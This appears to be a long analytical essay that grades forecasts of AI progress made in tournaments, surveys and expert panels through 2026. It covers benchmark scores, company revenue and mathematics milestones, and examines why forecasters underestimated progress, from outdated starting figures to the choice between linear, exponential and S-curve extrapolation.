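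In August 2023, before the 2024 results were known, Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecasts as a stand-in for them. Well-calibrated forecasters should see outcomes above their 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus put the chance of an outcome above the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts, it was 15% and 30%. This suggested that both groups underestimated progress and were overconfident, the superforecasters more so. The scores published in 2025 supported this ranking of the two groups.

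Discussion made the experts less accurate on another question, about how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them toward the superforecasters' figures, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The actual cost was higher than either group expected. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that AI developers had exceeded the forecast before its deadline.

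Discussion changed forecasts much less on the largest questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither superforecasters nor experts had changed the other group's views much. The experts remained more worried about the long run, especially about AI.

#### Too much hope for green technology

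The same participants expected green technology to progress faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes for the superforecasters and 0.60 million for the experts, about 32 and 60 times too high.

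The experts therefore came closer on AI and were further off on green technology, and in both fields they expected more progress than the superforecasters did. One explanation is that people who work on a technology know more about it, but that does not explain why the experts did worse on green technology. Another is the selection effect that AI Impacts proposed, in which people who are optimistic about a technology choose to work on it. Experts selected this way would look well informed when their technology advanced quickly and naive when it did not. Six outcomes in two fields are too few to decide between these explanations, but they are a reason not to treat the experts' more accurate AI forecasts as proof of greater skill.

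The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups (42% compared with 9%). This background may have made them more inclined to expect rapid progress in AI, but it does little to explain their optimism about hydrogen.

#### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered nuclear and biological weapons, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups among them was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

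Individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking each group's median improved accuracy considerably. Assuming no change worked well on the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, but it would have done poorly on the MATH benchmark. In October 2022 the record was 50%, and a forecast of no change would have been almost 20 points too low by June 2023.

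The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was significant.

Given this result, neither side can, for now, settle the disagreement about AI risk by pointing to a better record in the tournament. Short-run skill may still be relevant to forecasts for 2100, since a sample of this size could hide a weak relationship. The accuracy score also combines AI with carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so it does not test whether people who forecast AI benchmarks well hold particular views about AI.

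Even perfect forecasts of short-run trends might not settle when AI will transform the economy, because forecasters would still have to decide whether to trust a model that links the two. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates the date from the computing power needed to train such an AI, how quickly computing gets cheaper and how quickly spending grows. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, with the superforecasters' own figures for those trends, the model gave about a 35% chance of this transformation by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%, about a ninth of the model's figure.

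Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, which would be very weak evidence that they were right to be sceptical.

### Which errors recur

In all three tournaments, the clearest errors on AI benchmarks were underestimates of progress. Exceptions included the altered pictures and Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH, but no pool substantially overestimated progress on a major test of language or mathematics. On other quantities, forecasters erred in both directions, overestimating supercomputers, preprints, hydrogen and carbon capture, and underestimating spending on AI training.

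The participants who gave AI too little chance of passing mathematics tests were much too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air over the same period, so the pattern does not fit a general reluctance to expect change. Benchmarks may be different because a single result from one laboratory can raise a record overnight. The price of hydrogen falls only as companies build plants, and supercomputers take years to plan and pay for. If this difference explains the errors, forecasts could easily overestimate how quickly AI will spread through the economy while underestimating its test scores.

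In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' AI forecasts were less accurate than the experts', and Steinhardt ranked the Hypermind forecasters below both groups. These rankings are not fully independent, because the 2022 and Hypermind tournaments both used MATH and MMLU and had some participants in common. One of these participants did not answer the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result months before it became public.

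There were also few independent surprises. DeepMind's Chinchilla model raised the MMLU record in the spring of 2022, Minerva raised the MATH record that June, and GPT-4 raised the MMLU record again in March 2023. Models trained to reason at length reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in 2025. All four were advances in language models within about three and a half years, and later ones built on earlier ones. The errors in the Metaculus tournament are more independent, since Prieto found no obvious common cause behind the largest ones, but they were spread across several kinds of question and went in both directions.

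The strength of the evidence from the 2022 tournament depends on how closely its four AI outcomes were linked. Each outcome fell in roughly the top fifth of the superforecasters' forecast. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would see this about once in 600 tries, because 0.2⁴ is 0.0016. If one underlying advance drove all four, it would happen one time in five. For the experts, whose weakest miss was on QuALITY, the corresponding figures are about one in 28 and a little under one in two. The true probabilities lie somewhere between these extremes, so the tournament is fairly good evidence that superforecasters were biased on AI benchmarks in 2022 and much weaker evidence that the experts were.

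## Panels and small teams graded in 2025 and 2026

The people who forecast AI progress in 2025 and 2026 had used ChatGPT, and many knew that earlier forecasters had underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. Some predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the earlier forecasters had, but forecasts of company revenue and of AI performance on hard mathematics were still wrong by a wide margin.

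### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's 421 volunteer respondents made their forecasts for 2025 around the end of 2024. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI reports that 90% expected it by 2040 and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. If people with these views tend to overestimate how fast AI will progress, the group's forecasts for 2025 should have been too fast.

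Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

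| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

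The pace is the actual gain divided by the forecast gain. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which AI Digest added several weeks after the survey opened. Earlier respondents saw a FrontierMath record of 2% instead of 24%.

These forecasters had no clear bias on benchmarks. Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, but two were only just above it, and an unbiased pool could easily produce four out of five by chance (two-sided p = 0.375). The geometric mean of the five paces is about 1.1. The final RE-Bench score might have been higher, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and some of that model's strongest rivals hadn't been tested.

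Revenue was the largest miss, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of it. The $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the group underestimated growth despite expecting AI to transform the world within a decade or so.

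The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of the dangers of its own models, on a scale from low to critical in four areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The question on the fourth area, persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped that area. The forecasts implied about 1.6 rises out of three. If they were calibrated and the ratings were independent, all three would rise 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too slow, especially since OpenAI decides the ratings.

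Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin well within the range of chance. One good year of benchmark forecasts therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI, just as accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not favour any view about catastrophic risk.

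### The LEAP panel

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) chose whom to invite, so their panel is a better guide to professional opinion than a survey of volunteers from X. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Experts earn $2,000 for completing a full year of monthly surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

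Experts with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, while experts working at leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The results hardly changed when the organisers reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, so these imbalances do not explain the panel's errors.

| Question | When asked | Pool | Experts' median | Latest outcome |
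|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record | Summer 2025 | At most 339 experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 277 experts | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | November–December 2025 | Not stated | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
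| 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

#### Mathematics

The FrontierMath record was 19% when the panel first answered. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less by 2030, and only 23% of them gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The public's median forecast was 50%. Todd, who was on the panel, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline. Because a record cannot fall, the 2030 outcome will be above the experts' median.

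For the Millennium Prize question, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also includes forecasts from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published about a year later, gives the proof both in ordinary mathematics and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff directed 10,000 AI agents to find the proof.

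Independent checks also confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, as The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) report.

If the September proof settles the question, the experts' 10% for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. Their 20% for 2030 gets 0.64, and their 60% for 2040 gets 0.16. All three scores come from one event, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

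The panel's four professions added little variety to its forecasts. Computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar medians, as did superforecasters and the public. Individual experts differed much more. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance and another quarter gave 10% or less. Adding a fifth profession would probably not have changed the median much.

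Some panelists may have given low answers because they read the question as asking about the award of a prize rather than a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it awards one. Many panelists with low forecasts said this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. A panelist who was forecasting an award could have thought a proof fairly likely and still answered 3% for 2027.

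#### Questions that are still open

These four questions are a biased sample of the panel's forecasts. Scorers can already grade the FrontierMath and Millennium forecasts for 2030 only because AI beat them early. The median expert also expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips. Either forecast could still turn out too high. In the earlier tournaments, forecasters overestimated several quantities that depend on construction and investment.

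Todd reports that most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The organisers had shown them a 2024 level of 2%, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, the panelists expected AI use to double, and it grew by about 40%. They overestimated growth, but their forecast was still too low because the starting point was too low.

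### Abilities AI already had

On two LEAP questions, AI performance exceeded or nearly exceeded the forecast almost as soon as the panel made it. The survey that covered LiveCodeBench Pro closed on 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, the level the median expert expected in 2030. Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of the month.

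The percentages exaggerate this leap somewhat because the set had only 15 problems, so each one adds almost seven points. The best models had solved one problem each when the panel answered, and the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to expecting one more correct answer. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts still expected too little.

The other case concerns the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of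 the public 3.

On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the measured record had risen by about five-sixths of the amount the experts expected over more than eight months. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours in April. So the panelists were partly forecasting an ability that AI already had when they answered, but that METR had not yet measured.

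The experts' answers also imply an abrupt slowdown. A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, but their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a doubling about every three years after that. These are medians of separate answers, so possibly no single expert held both views, but together they are hard to defend. Superforecasters put the eight-hour horizon in 2028, earlier than the experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they had predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than experts had.

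Forecasters also underestimated what existing AI could do in biology. Epoch AI compares the AI Digest respondents' low forecast for OpenAI's biological risk rating with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk study. That study found that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much help AI gives. A group can make this error even if it is right about the future rate of progress, because it misjudges what AI can already do. Testing current models before asking for forecasts would reduce the error, but adding forecasters with the same outdated picture would not.

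### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027* made unusually aggressive predictions, and most of the measurable ones for 2025 were too fast. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July it revised this to about 75% after more data arrived, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The average combines overestimates and underestimates. AI 2027 predicted that the SWE-bench Verified record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the record reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. It also predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, which didn't happen until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Todd adds that AI 2027 predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September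 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, so they thought slower progress was more likely than not. A pace below 100% therefore does not show that they were biased.

Their verdict changed again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. That put this one measure five months ahead of AI 2027. They based the calculation on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In February, the AI Futures Project had graded a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up software research, as behind schedule.

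Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 or more by November, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them. If the estimate is right, the outcome was above the 96th percentile of that forecast, although the group expected AI to advance faster than almost anyone else did.

But this estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and if the total were 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be even smaller. The estimate also covers only one company. It is a serious sign that the August forecasts were too slow, but it does not yet establish an error of known size.

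METR (2025) reported a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a larger acceleration, a tripling of the pace of AI progress. The median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, assuming that AI had already outdone human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Both groups thought that better methods for improving a model after its initial training were the most likely source of an acceleration, and that a faster build-up of computing hardware was an unlikely one. A doubling at one company is not enough to tell whether those probabilities were too low.

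### Individual forecasters

Ajeya Cotra, who developed the "biological anchors" model, came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon, measured at 50% success, that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by year-end. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

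By early March, Cotra considered her 24-hour forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, completing almost 1.3 of the roughly 2.3 doublings from 5 hours to 24 with ten months left. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

The 95% interval around the 12-hour result runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is consistent with both almost no progress since January and a horizon well beyond Cotra's 80th percentile for December. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubts that METR will be able to build tests long enough to measure the best models at the end of 2026. Her forecast may therefore never be graded precisely, but her case shows that a forecaster who does well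 one year can still underestimate progress the next.

Todd's own forecasts also tended to be too low. As a LEAP panelist, he forecast a FrontierMath record of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early, and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which AI more than doubled by the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours while most panelists expected 3. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

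In October 2026 he compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. Superforecasters, for example, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

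The top and bottom of the ranking are better supported than the middle. LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually predicted faster progress. The two groups gave nearly the same answers for the time horizon and the Millennium Prize problems, so neither did clearly better on those questions.

Todd suggests that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. One case from LEAP roughly fits this pattern. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and would do so within about 12 to 18 months. A solution came after 20 months, but from OpenAI.

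### How the choice of forecasts and graders changes the verdict

Evidence for the opposite conclusion is easy to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four that failed were all too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

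Both verdicts can be correct because they cover different forecasts. The ledger includes people who made striking claims about AI, which are mostly predictions that something dramatic will happen soon. Todd concentrates on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI exceeded most expectations. He mentions more briefly that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

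Graders also judge similar predictions differently. The ledger counts Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. AI 2027 predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" that year, and the AI Futures Project graded that passage as fairly accurate. Despite the different wording, a grader could have passed or failed both predictions, depending on how generous they were.

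Numerical predictions leave less room for this, but still a good deal. The AI Futures Project's estimate of average progress in 2025 ranges from 58% to 84% of the predicted pace, depending on how it combines the predictions. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of its originally published curve, which contained an error. To its credit, the project discloses all these figures, so readers can choose for themselves.

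Forecasters who grade themselves can benefit from admitting an error. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. When he concluded that his forecasts were too slow, he admitted an error but also supported his argument. When people known for expecting AI soon make such admissions, these deserve less weight than the outcomes they cite, such as the FrontierMath score, which anyone can check.

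### How forecasts have moved

None of these groups' forecasts of human-level AI can be graded yet. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

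The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' curve reaches roughly 25% by 2042 and 50% in the late 2050s. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, or by 2042, combining individual answers that ranged from 10% to 70%. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but a team of eleven was at least as aggressive before ChatGPT as a panel of hundreds was three and a half years later. It is too early to tell whether either forecast is too slow or too fast.

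When outcomes are not yet known, revisions to forecasts can partly substitute for them. In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP's members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

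This is very weak evidence of bias. If the percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people made a large upward revision and 29 a large downward one, a split that chance would produce fairly often. They had all seen the same news, so they count as far fewer than 69 independent cases. Nordhaus's test needs at least two revisions, so the evidence of slow updating will be stronger if the same people raise their estimates again in 2027.

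The dates in the surveys of AI researchers moved much further between 2022 and 2023, 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so one surprise may explain both shifts. Most respondents were also different people. A single jump shows that the earlier dates were unstable, but not that the next revision will also be earlier.

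Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved their forecasts later and then earlier. In 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By February 2026, his median for the full automation of coding was the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo's was 2029. In August, Lifland's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was January 2030, and Kokotajlo's was November 2027.

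By November, all the authors expected that, if nobody deliberately slowed development, an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive in 2027. This is a harder milestone, and in August Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The authors name METR's report as the largest single influence, so their agreement counts as little more than one revision. Moving a forecast later and then earlier by a larger amount looks more like giving a lot of weight to the latest evidence than like updating slowly.

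Two pools of forecasters moved their dates later, in the wrong direction, on the one famous milestone that AI has since reached. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the surveyed researchers' date for solving long-standing problems in mathematics moved from 2050 to about 2054. A Metaculus question asked when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium Prize problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. With 14 forecasters, the median was December 2033 and the chance before 2030 was 39% (Metaculus, 2024). After three more joined, the median was December 2035 and the chance before 2030 was 27%. In such a small group, the three newcomers could account for the whole change.

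## Why the forecasts missed: evidence from forecasters' reasons

Many forecasters explain their numbers in a few sentences, called rationales, and some publish a post-mortem once the outcome is known. Neither is strong evidence of what caused an error. In the AI Digest survey, only 33 of the 317 people who forecast company revenue gave a reason. LEAP's experts wrote more, an average of 92 words per rationale, but a stated reason may not be what produced the number. Forecasters who write post-mortems already know which way they missed and can pick an explanation that fits.

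An experiment could give better evidence than forecasters' reasons, for example by showing a corrected starting figure to a random half of the forecasters. Neither Epoch AI nor the Forecasting Research Institute reports such an experiment for these forecasts, but arithmetic can often show whether a suspected mistake was large enough to explain the miss.

### Outdated starting points

On the AI Digest survey's revenue question, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The outcome was $30.4 billion. Tripling the outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Using the correct figure would have reduced the error by less than a third for someone who expected revenue to triple.

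Even this may overstate the harm from the outdated figure. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times that figure, which is more growth than most of these respondents expected in a year, but it equals growth of 2.5 times a year over the 16 months from August 2024 to December 2025. Growth of 2.5 times from the correct figure for the end of 2024 also gives $16 billion. A forecaster who noticed the August date and allowed for the extra months would therefore have reached the same forecast from either figure, though it is not known how many did so.

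Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a year, with total sales during 2025. Nine of the 33 rationales clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full-year total, and 22 were too vague to tell. Anyone who just multiplied the figure in the survey would have reached the same answer either way, so this confusion probably explains little of the forecasting error.

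The starting figure may have mattered more for FrontierMath, where the record shown to respondents rose from 2% to 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Later respondents could also have heard about o3 outside the survey, so the starting figure may not explain the whole change. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests. o3 scored at most about 19% on Epoch AI's tests, which determined the final score, so later respondents may have overshot slightly because their starting figure was too high.

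A record score can also understate what existing models can do collectively. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the four best models on LiveCodeBench Pro had not all solved the same problem, and had solved three between them. Compared with that total, GPT-5.2's five problems were a smaller leap than they seemed.

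### The shape of the curve

Todd blames some of his errors on thinking about scores in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A record that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, so the first doubling adds two points and the last adds 16. A forecaster who remembers the early gain of two points will expect 10% to become 12%.

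A score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. An S-curve avoids this problem because the odds of a correct answer, rather than the score, grow by a constant factor. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a low score but raises a score of 80% only to 89%.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of curve matters. The record score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, shortly before the LEAP panel first answered. The table shows three ways to extrapolate from those two scores.

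| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1.8 points a month | 34% | 50% |
| Exponential, doubling every 2.4 months | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| S-curve, odds doubling every 2.2 months | 77% | 98% |
| Actual record | 40.7% | 94% |

The straight line came closest for the end of 2025 but was far too low nine months later, when the S-curve was nearly right. The S-curve is also sensitive to its starting point. If the first score had been 2% instead of 1%, its forecasts would have been 65% and 94%.

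However, linear extrapolation does not explain the panel's error, because the median expert expected progress to slow down. The median forecasts were 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. The linear extrapolation reaches 75% in late 2027, three years earlier.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes experts who used the S-curve to reach opposite conclusions. One expert with a high forecast expected gains to accelerate as scores approached 50%. Many with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over and the curve would soon flatten. A symmetrical S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The record was 19%, so the steepest part could already have passed only if AI's ceiling on the test was below 38%. Some experts gave reasons for a low ceiling, such as a shortage of good mathematical training data or a belief that language models lack the necessary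 creativity. Others simply assumed that the curve was about to flatten.

Predicting when a curve will flatten is especially hard if the quantity has no known maximum, as with METR's time horizon. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and suggests that growth looked exponential because developers had added reasoning abilities to existing models, though it acknowledges that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks an analysis by a Wharton team, apparently the same paper, first among failed predictions of this kind, because the next model released did not follow the predicted curve. It ranks second a long series of energy forecasts that repeatedly predicted growth in solar power was about to level off. These examples are all failures, so they don't show how often such predictions come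 true.

### An old slow trend and a recent fast one

Forecasters who extend a trend must also decide how far back to look. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, starting from about five hours. If the horizon doubles every d days, after t days it will be 5 × 2^(t/d) hours. In her post-mortem, she calculated what three doubling times would have implied. She also noticed that she should have counted from 24 November 2025, when the record-holding model came out, instead of from the start of January. The last column uses the corrected date.

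| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | Counting from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Her forecast of 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 161 days, close to halfway between 212 and 118. She started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the answer a little in case progress had sped up, without calculating the implied doubling time. Todd says he also often forecast halfway between the two trends, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. AI then stayed on the faster trend.

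A compromise like this can be reasonable. Someone who cannot tell which trend will continue should usually put their median between the two, and their forecast will then be too low if the fast trend continues and too high if it doesn't. Cotra's clearer mistake was in her range, because she took the trend since 2024 seriously but set her 80th percentile at 40 hours, below the 43 hours that trend implied. She now thinks both her median and 80th percentile should have been higher.

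Cotra concludes that she would have done better to extrapolate only from the previous year's progress. In 2022, that rule would have given much too high a forecast for the MATH benchmark. The record had just risen by 43 points to 50%, and another rise of that size would have taken it to 93% by June 2023. The actual record by then was just under 70%.

A more cautious rule is to wait for a second surprise before updating. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that two models from late 2025 were well above expectations, but that this alone was not much of a reason to change a forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps. The author's view changed more when the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, also exceeded expectations. Waiting delays the update, which matters when the time horizon doubles every few months.

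### Guesses about laboratories and quick saturation

AI Digest's respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, more than on any other benchmark. Their median forecast was 62%, but the record reached 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen rationales and suggested two causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks would bring scrutiny. The published record depends on what companies disclose as well as on what their models can do, and these respondents expected too much secrecy.

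The same suspicion could have led respondents to underestimate OpenAI's biological risk rating. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main reason, because the suspicion should also have lowered their forecasts for the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, which they expected to rise. The larger error was that many respondents didn't expect models to be able to give non-experts meaningful help with existing threats. They argued that models would struggle to invent truly new ones, which Epoch AI thinks was correct.

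On SWE-bench Verified, the software test, the median forecast was 88%, but the record reached only 80.9%. Respondents argued that companies would train their models for the test, and that scores tend to rise quickly to the maximum once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds the shortfall puzzling. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since they make up only about 5 to 10% of the test. But the many models Epoch AI has run have together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% meant that one model would do slightly better than all of them combined.

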